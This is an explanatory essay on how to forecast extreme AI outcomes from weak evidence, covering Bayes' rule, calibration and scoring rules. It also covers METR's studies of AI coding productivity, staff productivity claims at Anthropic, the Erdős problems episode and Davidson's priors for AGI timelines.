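# Forecasting extreme AI outcomes from weak evidence, and checking the forecasts

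## Priors, evidence and calibration in brief

Forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) often concern extreme outcomes. Some are events that most people would consider very unlikely, such as human extinction through AI. Others are quantities far outside their historical range, such as a world economy that grows by 30% a year. Companies, economists, tournament forecasters and essayists all publish such forecasts. Because these outcomes have no precedent, forecasters have little evidence and rely on short trends, simple models and anecdotes about what AI systems have done recently.

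Suppose a forecaster reads a post by an engineer who says an AI system finished in one afternoon a job her team had set aside a month for. Nobody has checked the story. How much should it raise the forecaster's probability that AI will bring growth of 30% a year within fifteen years?

Bayes' rule, the rule of probability theory for changing a belief in the light of evidence, gives the form of the answer. The forecaster needs a prior, which is the probability he gave the claim before he read the post. He also needs a likelihood ratio: how much more probable the post is if the claim is true than if it is false. The University of Dundee's *Bayes’ rule* gives the odds form:

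posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

A prior of 2% means odds of 2 to 98, or 1 to 49. If the likelihood ratio is 3, the posterior odds are 3 to 49, which is a probability of 3/52, or about 6%. The forecaster should roughly triple his estimate because of the post, but still think the outcome very unlikely. He would need a likelihood ratio of 49 to reach even odds from the same prior.

Most of the difficulty lies in estimating the "if it is false" half of the ratio. Perhaps there is a 90% chance of reading such a post from an engineer in a world headed for explosive growth. If the chance is 30% in a world where AI turns out to be a useful but ordinary technology, the ratio is 3. If it is 75%, the ratio is 1.2, and the 2% becomes 2.4%. Evidence with a ratio close to 1 is weak, and a single informal report is usually weak in this sense. Whether many such reports add up to stronger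 evidence depends on how independent they are, which the next section discusses.

The prior matters as much. A forecaster who began at 20% and accepted the same ratio of 3 would end at 43%, so two people can agree on how strong the engineer's post is as evidence and still reach very different probabilities. When similar events have happened before, forecasters usually base the prior on how often they happened (the base rate). For an event without precedent, forecasters first have to argue about what counts as similar.

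People also misjudge likelihood ratios systematically. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) showed 500 people signals of sixteen different strengths about a question with two equally probable answers. When a signal pointed to the right answer less than 60% of the time (a likelihood ratio below 1.5), people changed their estimates too much, and they treated the weakest signals as about twice as strong as they were. When it was right at least two thirds of the time (a ratio of at least 2), they changed their estimates too little. Blanket advice to "update less" on informal reports would therefore be wrong for a report with a ratio of 3. However, everyone in the experiment started from a prior of 50%, and nobody knows whether people behave the same way from 2%.

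Augenblick and colleagues found a similar pattern where real money was at stake, in betting on more than 20,000 sporting events and in options on the S&P 500 share index. Prices swung too much when the outcome was far off and a day's news carried little information, but the excess swings disappeared or reversed near the end. Most questions about extreme AI outcomes are years from an answer. If the pattern also holds for them, forecasters are more likely to overreact to news than to underreact.

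### Rare events and quantities without a ceiling

It is hard to put a sensible number on the chance of a rare event. In *How Not To Predict The Future* (2024), Hickman gives an example from her own forecasting. In September 2022 she estimated the probability that Xi Jinping would still be general secretary of the Chinese Communist Party at the end of the year. She listed the ways in which he might not be (death, a new title, a coup, a wish to retire), gave each a small probability, and arrived at 72% that he would stay. The crowd on the forecasting platform estimated 94%. She blames her method, because it is easy to keep thinking of more ways and very hard to guess the true size of a tiny probability. With thirty-three independent ways at 1% each, the probability that Xi stays is 72%; at 0.1% each, it is 97%. People don't learn to feel the difference between 1% and 0.1% from ordinary experience,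 yet a forecast of a rare event may depend almost entirely on that difference.

A quantity that can grow without bound is hard to forecast for another reason. Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020), in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, start from the ordinary formula for exponential growth,

X(t) = X(0) · e^(rt)

where X is the quantity, r its average growth rate and t the time elapsed. Over a century, a rate of 2% a year multiplies X by about 7, a rate of 3% by 20, and a rate of 10% by 22,000. The rate sits in the exponent, so a modest error in it becomes an enormous error in X. Uncertainty about r that looks tame therefore produces a heavy-tailed distribution of X, meaning one that leaves appreciable probability on values far from the centre. In one such distribution that Taleb and colleagues draw, half of all outcomes lie below 13% of the mean. A forecaster who names the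 middle outcome and another who names the average would differ by a factor of nearly eight without disagreeing about anything.

They conclude that a single-number forecast of such a quantity is worthless, and that for risks to survival one should demand evidence of safety before evidence of harm. The first conclusion is persuasive. The second is hard to apply, because without some judgement of probability every imaginable disaster would qualify for the same precautions. They were also writing about pandemics, where there is a long record from which to estimate the tail, and there is no such record for growth after advanced AI.

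One solution is to turn the quantity into a yes-or-no question, such as whether world output will grow by more than 30% in some year before 2050. Such a question can resolve, meaning that its answer becomes known and anyone can score the forecasts against it. The drawback is that growth of 31% and growth of 3,000% count as the same event.

### Calibration, accuracy and two scores

A forecaster is calibrated if about 10% of the events to which she gives a 10% chance happen, and likewise for the other probabilities she states. Calibration is a property of many forecasts taken together. A single outcome cannot show that a single probability was wrong, unless the probability was 0 or 1. Just before the votes of 2016, the election analyst Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 29% chance of winning, and a group of highly rated forecasters gave Brexit a 23% chance. Both events happened, as events with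 such probabilities sometimes do. Scott Alexander's *A Failure, But Not Of Prediction* (2020) cites both figures in the forecasters' defence.

The outcome still carries some information, and Bayes' rule can be used to calculate how much. If one forecaster gave an event a 3% chance, another gave it 30%, and the event occurs, the likelihood ratio is 10 in favour of the second forecaster. That is a reason to look harder at the first forecaster's method, but it would not outweigh a long record of good forecasts.

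Calibration is also a much weaker standard than accuracy. *Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) describes a place where it rains on every odd day and never on an even one. One forecaster says 100% on odd days and 0% on even days, while another says 50% every day. Both are perfectly calibrated, since it rains on half the days for which the second forecaster said 50%, but only the first helps someone decide whether to carry an umbrella. A third forecaster, who says 75% on odd days and 25% on even days, is badly calibrated but still more useful than the second, because her forecasts distinguish wet days from dry ones. A forecaster can even be calibrated without knowing anything about the weather. Foster and Hart cite a 1998 theorem showing that a mechanical procedure can guarantee calibration in the long run, whatever the weather does.

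Forecasters use scoring rules to measure both qualities at once. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecast of 3% for an event that then happens scores (0.03 − 1)², or 0.94, close to the worst possible score of 1. The log score is minus the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. For the same forecast, using natural logarithms, it is 3.5. Lower is better for both scores. Both are also "strictly proper", as *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (2020) notes, meaning that a forecaster minimises her expected score only by stating the probability she believes. In the rain example, the average Brier scores are 0 for the perfect forecaster, 0.0625 for the one who says 75% and 25%, and 0.25 for the one who always says 50%.

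The Brier score and the log score treat forecasts of rare events differently. Suppose that the true chance of an earthquake is 0.1%. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) shows that a forecast of exactly zero will, on average, get a better Brier score than any forecast above 0.2%, twice the true value. A forecaster who rules out an earthquake will therefore beat one who says 0.3%, on average, even though the second is right that an earthquake is possible. *The problem with the Brier score* argues for this reason that nobody should use the rule to compare forecasts of very unlikely events, since it encourages probabilities that are too small. Under the log score, the penalty grows without limit as a forecaster becomes more certain of the wrong outcome, and a forecast of zero for something that happens receives an infinite penalty. Anyone who scores forecasts of extreme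 outcomes therefore has to decide whether it is worse to overstate a small chance or to dismiss it, because the choice of rule partly determines which forecasts score best.

Neither rule helps much with a handful of cases. The true probabilities are unobservable, and with few outcomes, as *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (2025) points out, chance alone can push a score well away from its expected value. (How many outcomes a fair test of rare-event forecasts would need is a question for the section on human extinction.)

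### Believing too readily, and not at all

Forecasters can be miscalibrated by believing too readily or too reluctantly. Hickman gives an example of the first from INFER, a forecasting platform that the US government uses, where a question asked whether Myanmar would hold national elections by the end of 2023. In February of that year, forecasters noticed that the ruling junta had published new election rules and planned to test voting machines. Within a month the crowd's forecast rose from 35% to 58%, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 2.6. But a junta that only wants to look as if it will hold elections also publishes rules. No further sign of a vote appeared, and by December the forecast was near zero.

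As argued above, the missing election does not prove the 58% wrong. A better reason to doubt it comes from Chinmay Ingalagavi, the forecaster who gave Hickman the example. He said that when everyone around him is raising their numbers, he easily forgets how much of the news his last forecast had already allowed for. Raising his forecast again for that news would count the same evidence twice.

The opposite fault is to assume that "nothing ever happens", as internet slang puts it. In *Against "Nothing Ever Happens"*, Zucker grants that this is a reasonable default, because most predicted catastrophes do not arrive and on most days things go on roughly as before. A good deal of history supports it as a prior. Alexander recalls that in 2014 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention warned that there could be a million Ebola cases by the end of the year, and the epidemic stopped at about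 30,000. The warning may have helped to stop it, which is one more reason why it is hard to judge forecasts by their outcomes.

A prior becomes a problem when a forecaster gives it as the answer to every question, whatever the evidence. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Rock is Strong*, retells a parable of Alexander's about a night guard in a building that hardly anyone would want to rob. Every noise the guard has checked was the wind, so he learns to ignore noises. He will be right almost every night, but he is worthless as a guard because he would say "wind" with or without a robber, which gives his word a likelihood ratio of 1. If one noise in a thousand is a robber, a guard who always says 0% and a guard who always says 0.1% have almost identical average Brier scores. Only the log score separates them sharply, and it does so on the night of the robbery.

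Protos' *This bot only bets 'No' on Polymarket* describes a program that only bets against events happening on that prediction market. Its creator keeps losing money. A "No" bet that costs 97 cents and pays a dollar loses money on average if the event happens more than 3 times in 100, so a bettor can win nearly every bet and still lose money overall.

The standard example of the habit, though one to treat with care, comes from early 2020. On 28 January, when the World Health Organization had just counted 2,798 cases, Good Judgment Open posted the question *How many total cases of Wuhan coronavirus (2019-nCoV) will have been reported* (2020), which covered the total as of 20 March. On 20 February a group of superforecasters, people with a record of high accuracy in tournaments on short-range questions, gave a probability of 3% to more than 200,000 cases. The Winton Centre's *It's the ignorance,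 stupid* reports that they saw no reason to change this two weeks later. On 13 March, after the World Health Organization had declared a pandemic, Eurasia Group's *Superforecaster Fridays* (2020) reported that they had raised it to 13%. The question resolved as "More than 200,000".

The Winton Centre takes the 3% as a lesson in overconfidence, while Alexander takes it as a sign that what happened was hard to foresee, noting that the stock market had reached a record high on 12 February. Nobody can settle this from the outcome alone. The 13% is easier to criticise, because the criticism can rest on what the forecasters knew that day. Eurasia Group gave the count on 12 March as 125,288, up about 7,000 in a day, and extended it in a straight line to roughly 190,000. But epidemics grow by percentages, and that day's increase was about 6%. Eight more days at 6% leads to almost exactly 200,000,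 so a probability nearer to 50% would have been easy to defend.

Much of the press dismissed the risk outright instead of giving it a low probability. Zucker quotes a Vox tweet of 31 January: "Is this going to be a deadly pandemic? No." Alexander would ask its writers what probability of a pandemic they had in mind. If it was 10%, he argues, they should have made the one-in-ten chance of a global disaster their headline, and that chance was reason enough to prepare. They had waited for proof of a pandemic and treated its absence as proof that there would be none. Kelsey Piper, also a reporter at Vox, gave her readers some warning on 6 February. She wrote that the virus probably would not become a nightmare pandemic but still might, and urged them to stock up on essentials.

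The cases below include informal reports that others could check and dated forecasts, from 1960 to the present decade, whose outcomes are known or soon will be. Other cases concern transformative AI, explosive economic growth and human extinction. No outcomes are available for these, so we can examine only the priors and the reasoning.

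## Reports of what AI can do, and what checking them found

Programmers have published many unchecked stories like the engineer's in the previous section. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, has tried since 2025 to find out how far these stories can be trusted. Its results help show how likely people are to make such reports when the reports are false.

### A trial decided by coin flips

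METR ran a randomised trial between February and June 2025 (Becker, Rush and colleagues, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, 2025). The sixteen programmers who took part regularly worked on open-source projects (ones whose code anyone may read and offer to improve) and had done so for an average of five years. The projects were old, averaged more than a million lines of code, and had strict standards for new code.

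The programmers each listed real jobs that their projects needed, such as bug fixes and new features, and forecast how long each job would take them with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use generative AI for each job. When they could, they were free to use any tool or none, and most chose the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models of the time. The programmers finished 246 jobs of about two hours each, 136 with AI allowed and 110 with it forbidden, and METR paid them $150 an hour.

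Earlier field studies had counted lines of code or the number of changes a programmer submitted. AI can raise such counts without getting any more work done, for instance by writing longer code. (In METR's trial, programmers produced 47% more lines per hour of forecast work when they could use AI.) METR avoided the problem by fixing the jobs before the coin flip and measuring only the time they took:

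S = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI disallowed) − 1

Before the trial, the programmers expected S to be −24%, meaning that AI would cut their working time by about a quarter. Afterwards they believed it had been −20%. It was actually +19%, so AI had slowed them down without their noticing. METR (2026) gives the confidence interval (roughly, the range of effects compatible with the data) as +2% to +39%. METR also explained the design to 34 economists and 54 machine-learning specialists and offered to pay them for accuracy. Their predictions were further off than the programmers': on average, the economists expected AI to shorten the jobs by 39% and the specialists by 38%. The trial also affected the grading of *AI 2027*, a scenario covered in its own section below.

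The programmers who had the mistaken impression also recorded the correct times, and METR compared some of these records with videos of their screens. They also forecast single jobs quite well, with a correlation of about 0.6 between their forecasts and the times they later needed. They went wrong only when they had to compare a job they had done with AI to the same job without it, which they had never seen. Because a coin flip decided which jobs could be done with AI, the study did not need them to make that comparison.

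The videos show that when the programmers used AI, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing instructions, waiting for answers and reviewing them. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five: too much optimism about the tools, the programmers' long familiarity with their projects, the size of those projects, unreliable AI output, and unwritten knowledge that the AI lacked. Familiarity and size matter much less to someone starting a small program from scratch, and Becker and colleagues warn against extending the result to such work or to later AI systems.

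The trial is weaker evidence than its headline suggests that the AI of early 2025 slowed programmers down in general. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study* treats it as one draw from the many trials that other researchers might have run with other programmers and projects. One study can't show how much the results would vary between such trials, so the analysis takes that spread from collections of medical and economic trials, and also tries a vaguer prior. Depending on the choice, the probability that AI slowed programmers on average is between 66% and 79%. The prior odds of a slowdown were roughly even, so the trial provided a likelihood ratio of between about 2 and 4 in favour of one.

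The trial is better evidence on whether programmers can feel the effect of AI on their own speed. Their average guess was off by about 40 percentage points. If the programmers had made independent mistakes, some would have guessed too high and others too low, and the average of the sixteen guesses would have been fairly close to the truth. They must therefore have shared an error. However, sixteen people is a small sample, and METR knows of no other study that collected both impressions and measurements from the same people on the same question.

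### Programmers who would not work without AI

In August 2025 METR started a second trial with newer tools, more than 800 jobs and 57 programmers, ten of whom had been in the first trial. In February 2026 it estimated that AI cut the time per job by 18% for the ten returning programmers, with an interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase. For the 47 newcomers it estimated a 4% cut, with an interval from a 15% cut to a 9% increase. Both intervals include zero, so these figures alone can't rule out that AI made no difference.

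METR thinks the true benefit of AI was probably larger than the trial measured. By late 2025, many programmers refused to take part because random assignment would have forced them to do half their work without AI. Among those who did join, between 30% and 50% told METR that they kept some jobs out of the trial for the same reason. One wrote that he avoided jobs that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him twenty. Some programmers also left jobs unfinished when they were assigned to do them without AI, and one finished none of those jobs.

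Suppose that AI saves a programmer 5% of the time on half of his jobs and 50% on the other half, and that all the jobs are equally long. His average saving is 27.5%, but if he submits only the first half to the trial, METR will measure 5%. METR will also underestimate the saving if the programmers who benefit most decline to take part. It had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which gave programmers less reason to join, and some of them ran several AI agents at once and could no longer say how long any one job had taken. METR concluded that its data were "only very weak evidence" for the size of the improvement.

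Programmers who refuse to work without AI may just like working with it. Programmers in the first trial also believed in their tools, while the tools were slowing them down, and some of them said AI made the work less of an effort. A programmer who thinks he saves 20% could easily be imagining it, but he is much less likely to mistake two hours of work for twenty. A forecaster should therefore give more weight to refusals that come with claims of that size, provided that the claims concern the time for a particular job and the programmer has done similar jobs by hand.

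Selection may have affected the first trial as well. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant writes that he held back important or daunting tasks in case he was randomly assigned to do them without AI. He found it believable that AI had slowed him down in early 2025, but much harder to believe that it still would a few months later, because the models had improved so much. If he and METR are right, the trial's finding of a 19% slowdown was out of date within a year.

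### Threefold speed, and the seven largest claims

Between February and April 2026, METR then surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and company founders, about how AI affected their work. The median respondent said AI made their work three times as fast. METR also asked in three different ways how much more valuable the work had become, and the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times.

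The speedup and the gain in value differ because AI changes which jobs people take on. A researcher may have an AI build an interactive chart of her data in ten minutes, when making it by hand would have taken two days. The speedup on that job is enormous, but the chart isn't worth two days of her time, so she would never have made it by hand. METR regards the gain in value as closer to what matters for the pace of research, and expects the speedup to usually overstate it.

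The answers may still be too high. Respondents estimated that AI made their work about 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, during the period when METR's first trial measured a slowdown. The trial involved different people doing different work, so neither figure refutes the other. METR's own employees, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR suspects, without much confidence, that this knowledge made their answers more accurate, although they may also have overcorrected. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and enthusiasts may have been the most likely to do so.

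METR also looked closely at the seven people who had claimed, on at least two of the value questions, that AI made their work ten or more times as valuable. Two had published work that METR could inspect, and METR was confident that both had overstated the gain. Another two described their AI agents in ways that didn't match what METR knew of the agents' abilities. One did seem to have agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, but METR thought he was producing more work, or producing it faster, without a matching increase in its value. The last two had given too little detail to judge. METR confirmed none of the seven claims as stated. The sample is small, but these were the most extreme answers in the survey, and people are most likely to repeat extreme answers.

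Enthusiasts stayed out of the second trial, so its time savings of 4% and 18% are probably too small. They may have been overrepresented in the survey, so the threefold speed reported there, equivalent to a time saving of 67%, is probably too large. The range between the trial and survey estimates is wide, but it is more useful than either source's estimate alone.

### What Anthropic's staff said, and what METR measured

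The most dramatic reports come from inside the AI companies. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, polled its staff in March 2026, and the median respondent claimed to produce four times as much with AI as without it. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by Redwood Research, criticized the company for publishing almost nothing about how it had asked the question or how far it believed the answers. Without knowing who answered and how they understood the question, a reader can't tell how often a company with much smaller gains would have got the same result. Redwood Research still regards careful surveys of staff and managers as one of the best ways to find out how fast such companies are progressing.

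Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to reach an estimate without asking anyone how productive they felt. He started from Anthropic's statement that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Suppose that a researcher spent a share β of her time on code before AI arrived, that her code output rises by a factor M, and that everything else she does stays the same. In a standard economic model of production, her total output then rises by the factor

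U = M^β

If code output rises 8-fold (M = 8) and β = 0.5, the gain in research output, U, is the square root of 8, or about 2.8. This result hardly changes under other reasonable assumptions about how easily code and other work can substitute for each other. It changes more if AI writes longer code for the same purpose. Kwa used a shaky estimate from METR's first trial that AI makes code 1.83 times as long, which cuts the real increase in code from 8 to 4.4 and the gain in research output to roughly 2. His own best guess for the gain was 2.5. He warned that others at METR disagreed with his assumptions and his conclusion, and that only an AI had checked the mathematics.

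Progress depends on computing power as well as labour, so a company whose researchers each produce 2.8 times as much makes progress less than 2.8 times as fast. Kwa cites the researcher Ryan Greenblatt's suggestion to raise the gain in labour to the power 0.55, which gives a speedup of about 1.8 times.

METR could test such estimates between August and October 2026, when Anthropic gave it access to internal data, unreleased models and staff. By then, employees who used the best internal model claimed in informal polls to be about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express. The scores of Anthropic's models on the company's own index of benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (interval 1.5 to 2.8). Overall, METR judged that progress on well-specified tasks had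 roughly doubled in speed, but it would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

*Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), a report by the news site Infobae, says that METR treated the twelvefold claims as very weak evidence because employees had answered with little thought and because one person's gain is not the same as the whole company's. Greenblatt's exponent helps to separate these two problems. If every researcher at Anthropic had become 12 times as productive, progress would have sped up by a factor of about 3.9. To get the measured 1.9 from AI alone, each would have had to become about 3.2 times as productive. On these assumptions, employees overstated their own gains almost fourfold, and the difference between individual and company gains explains the rest of the gap.

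However, the reports were right about the direction. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration and that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Mowshowitz was surprised by their surprise, since people inside the companies had been announcing the acceleration for months. His criticism is fair, because a sceptic who remembered the 2025 trial and dismissed every report from Anthropic's staff would have missed the doubling, if METR is right about it.

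Outsiders have to take that partly on trust, because the company blacked out most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR discloses this in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Infobae also reports two doubts METR has about the benchmark figure. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and AI may improve faster on these than on others. Progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison.

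### How twenty reports combine

Consider a forecaster who, before reading any of this, gives a probability of 10% to the claim that a new AI tool makes experienced programmers much faster. He then reads twenty enthusiastic posts by programmers. Each post, taken alone, has a likelihood ratio of 1.5. If the posts are independent, he can multiply these ratios:

posterior odds = (1/9) × 1.5²⁰ ≈ 369

This corresponds to a probability of about 99.7%. Twenty pieces of weak evidence have made him almost certain.

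Posts are independent if, once we know whether the claim is true, reading one post doesn't help us predict what the next will contain. Programmers' posts don't meet this condition, because the writers use the same few tools, read one another, and all have to compare their work with an imaginary version of it without AI. The first METR trial, discussed earlier, is direct evidence of a shared error.

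A rule of thumb from statistics gives a rough correction. If n measurements all have a correlation of ρ with one another, their average is only as precise as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent measurements. With twenty reports and a correlation of 0.5, that is 20/10.5, or about 1.9. The combined likelihood ratio falls from more than 3,000 to 1.5^1.9, or about 2.2, and the forecaster's 10% becomes 19%. More posts would hardly help him. As n grows, the formula approaches 1/ρ, which is 2 in this case, so even a million posts would leave him at 20%.

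| How the twenty favourable reports arose | Equivalent number of independent reports | Probability, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 20 | 99.7% |
| With a correlation of 0.1 | 6.9 | 65% |
| With a correlation of 0.5 | 1.9 | 19% |
| From a source that publishes only favourable ones | about 0 | about 10% |

Nobody knows how correlated programmers' posts are, and the claim is probably true if the correlation is 0.1 but probably false if it is 0.5. The forecaster can find a similar limit without the formula. Suppose there is a 25% chance that programmers would feel faster with the new tool whether or not it helped them. Then the probability of seeing the twenty posts is at least 25% even if the claim is false. It is at most 100% if the claim is true, so the likelihood ratio of all the posts together is at most 4, and the forecaster's probability for the claim can't exceed 31%.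 To go higher, he needs evidence that this shared feeling can't explain, such as a single randomized trial, which can be more informative than another thousand posts.

The last row of the table is about selection. Suppose 1,000 programmers try the tool. If it makes programmers much faster, 600 will have a good experience, and if it doesn't, 400 will. A good report from one programmer picked at random then has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, as before. Now suppose only people with good experiences post about them, and the forecaster sees twenty of their posts. He would have seen twenty either way, because even 400 is far more than twenty. The posts are therefore almost no evidence about whether the tool makes programmers much faster, even if each one is sincere and accurate.

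He would learn more by picking twenty of the thousand at random and asking them, even if their reports were less impressive. If twelve had good experiences and eight had bad ones, the eight would cancel eight of the twelve. The remaining four give a ratio of 1.5⁴, or about 5, which raises his estimate from 10% to 36%. A reader of success stories should therefore ask how many people tried before asking how good the stories are. The same selection problem made METR's second trial so hard to interpret, although there the missing cases were successes.

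Biased reports are more useful when we track how they change. If a person always overstates her gain by the same factor, dividing this year's report by last year's cancels that factor. Anthropic's staff went from claiming a 4-fold gain to claiming a 12-fold gain within seven months, and constant exaggeration can't explain the increase. But the exaggeration may not be constant, since enthusiasm can spread through a company, and the polls may have reached different people or asked different questions. METR wants to survey the same respondents repeatedly, partly to compare the gains they expect with the gains they report later.

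### Is strong evidence common?

Mark Xu has argued that even a cautious forecaster should often change an estimate a lot on somebody's word. For example, someone once asked his name, and he answered "Mark Xu". Afterwards that person would probably have accepted a bet at odds of 20 to 1 that his driving licence said the same. The prior odds that a stranger has this name are, generously, 1 to 1,000,000, so his answer must have had a likelihood ratio of 20,000,000. That is about 24 bits of evidence, where each bit doubles the odds.

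Xu thinks such ratios are very common. A Wikipedia page that names a country's capital is very strong evidence of what the capital is, and a person's claim that he can juggle is very strong evidence that he can. Xu concludes that extraordinary evidence is more common than people think, though extraordinary claims may well need it. He also warns that people who work through Bayes' rule explicitly, as this section does, may drift towards middling probabilities. The experiments by Augenblick and colleagues partly support him, since participants moved too little when the evidence was strong.

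The argument is sound but limited. The 24 bits come from the fact that a man with another name is very unlikely to say he is "Mark Xu". People seldom lie about their names and almost never get them wrong, and someone who wanted to give a false name would have a million others to choose from.

The ratio is much smaller if any of these conditions is missing. If you ask a stranger whether he is honest, he will say yes either way, so you learn almost nothing from his answer. Questions with only two possible answers are especially prone to this. For a "yes" to reach Xu's ratio of 20,000,000, the source could say yes at most once in every 20,000,000 cases where the true answer is no. So the reply to Xu is that strong evidence is common for routine facts from honest sources, but most of the questions people argue about are of another sort.

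The programmers are a good test of both positions, because they were honest and expert and were still wrong about one thing. On the routine question of how long a job took, their word was good enough for METR to base its trial on it. On the question of whether AI had made them faster, they gave the wrong sign. If 90% of programmers would report a speed-up when there is one, and 70% would report it when there isn't, such a report has a ratio of about 1.3, or less than half a bit. (Those percentages are invented, but the trial makes a high second figure plausible.)

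A report that an AI system has done a particular thing can be much stronger evidence, especially if the writer shows the result, because other people can check it, for example by running the program. Becker and colleagues had early evidence that AI agents based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, working alone, could often write the core code needed for tasks in some of the same projects, though they tended to leave out tests and documentation. So in the first half of 2025 a programmer could correctly report that AI had written working code for his project, and then wrongly conclude that it was saving him time.

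The engineer's post from the previous section mixes both kinds of claim. She says an AI finished a piece of software in one afternoon. This is a routine fact, and I see little reason to doubt it if she publishes the software. Xu's argument applies to this part of her post. She also says the job would otherwise have taken a month, which is a guess about something that never happened. Her team had set aside a month, but teams also finish early or drop half of the plan. METR's trials apply to this guess.

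Even if a check confirmed her whole story, it would be only weak evidence for explosive economic growth. Suppose that programmers become much faster in 90% of the possible futures with such growth, and in 60% of those without it, since an ordinary useful technology could also speed them up. Certainty that programmers have become much faster then has a likelihood ratio of only 1.5 for explosive growth, and moves a forecaster from 2% to 3%. If programmers' reports are evidence about growth only because they are evidence of this speedup, no number of them can raise the forecast above 3%. Most arguments from anecdotes to extreme outcomes have several such steps, and each step weakens the evidence further.

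### The Erdős problems

Claims about mathematics should be easier to check than claims about working speed, since other mathematicians can read a proof. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left many unsolved problems, and Thomas Bloom, a mathematician in Britain, keeps a public list of them online. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a vice-president at OpenAI, announced that the company's model GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems from the list and made progress on eleven others.

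Bloom corrected Weil almost at once, and Weil withdrew the claim. On Bloom's website, "open" meant only that he himself did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had searched the literature and found papers that already contained solutions to the problems.

In Xu's terms the announcement looked like strong evidence. It was specific, it came from a senior person at the company, and anyone who knew the subject could check it, as Bloom quickly did. The claim was false because everyone except Bloom took the word "open" to mean more than it did. Reports can be false for reasons other than lying or wishful thinking, and a reader who allows only for those two will underestimate the chance of seeing such a report when its claim is false, and so set the likelihood ratio too high.

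After the correction, a forecaster should have dropped the claim that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems, but still counted the episode as some evidence of mathematical understanding. The model had recognised answers to difficult questions in papers that Bloom had missed, and those papers may have worded the questions quite differently. That is a useful ability, and it made later success with unsolved problems a little more probable. Within a few months, AI systems began to produce new proofs for problems on Bloom's list. In January 2026 mathematicians credited one of these proofs, for problem 728, largely to GPT-5.2 and a proof-writing system called Aristotle.

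The mathematician Terence Tao, who keeps a tally of what AI has contributed to the Erdős problems, has cautioned that people announce successes and rarely mention failed attempts. Unreported failures don't make a proof any less correct, but they make estimates of the AI's ability much less reliable. If a system solves seven problems, its success rate could be 70% or 1%, depending on whether it was tried on ten problems or seven hundred, and the seven announcements would read the same either way.

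The false claim of October 2025 was therefore a better guide to what was coming than to what GPT-5 had done. People who laughed at it were right about the ten problems. Any who also inferred that AI would not solve such problems for many years were proved wrong within three months, and the correction had given them no evidence for that inference.

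## Two starting probabilities for transformative AI

The forecaster in the previous section started from 2% or 10%, chosen only to keep the arithmetic easy. Nobody has built transformative AI, so a real forecaster has to argue for a starting probability. Two published arguments give very different ones. Counting the years of research without success gives about 8% by 2036, while multiplying the probabilities of all the events it would require gives 0.4% by 2043.

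### Counting years without success

Davidson (2021) wrote *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on the risks of advanced AI. He forecast artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he meant computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research is usually said to have begun, and who has since learned only how much effort people put into the field each year and that they have not yet built AGI. The probability this person should give AGI is therefore only a prior.

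The oldest method for such questions is Laplace's rule of succession. Laplace imagined someone who knows only that the sun has risen on each of N days. If she starts out thinking every possible daily chance of a sunrise equally likely, she should give a probability of (N + 1)/(N + 2) that the sun will rise the next day. By the same reasoning, 64 years of research without AGI, up to the end of 2020, give a probability of 65/66 that the next year will also pass without it. The fraction rises slightly with each further year without AGI, and multiplying the fractions for 2021 through 2036 gives about an 80% chance of no AGI by the end of 2036, and so about a 20% chance of AGI by then.

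Davidson thinks this is much too high. Before the first year of research, Laplace's rule gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving in that year and a 91% chance within ten years. Ambitious research projects almost never succeed that quickly, and someone who starts out so optimistic will still be too optimistic after 64 failures. The rule's answer also depends on how long each attempt is assumed to last. If each lasts two years instead of one, the chance of success in the first decade is 83%, and if each lasts a month, it is 99%.

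His solution is to choose a more sensible chance for the first year, the first-trial probability. If this is 1/N, then after n failed years the chance of success in the next year is

1/(N + n)

and the chance of success at some point in the next m years works out as

m/(N + n + m − 1)

Laplace's rule is the case where N is 2. (The full model has another setting, which controls how fast failures lower the estimate. These formulas use the value Davidson prefers, and the other values he finds reasonable change the result little.)

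| First-trial probability | Even odds of AGI, as seen from 1956 | Chance of AGI in 2021–2036 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/100 | by about 2055 | 8.9% |
| 1/300 | by about 2255 | 4.2% |
| 1/1000 | by about 2955 | 1.5% |

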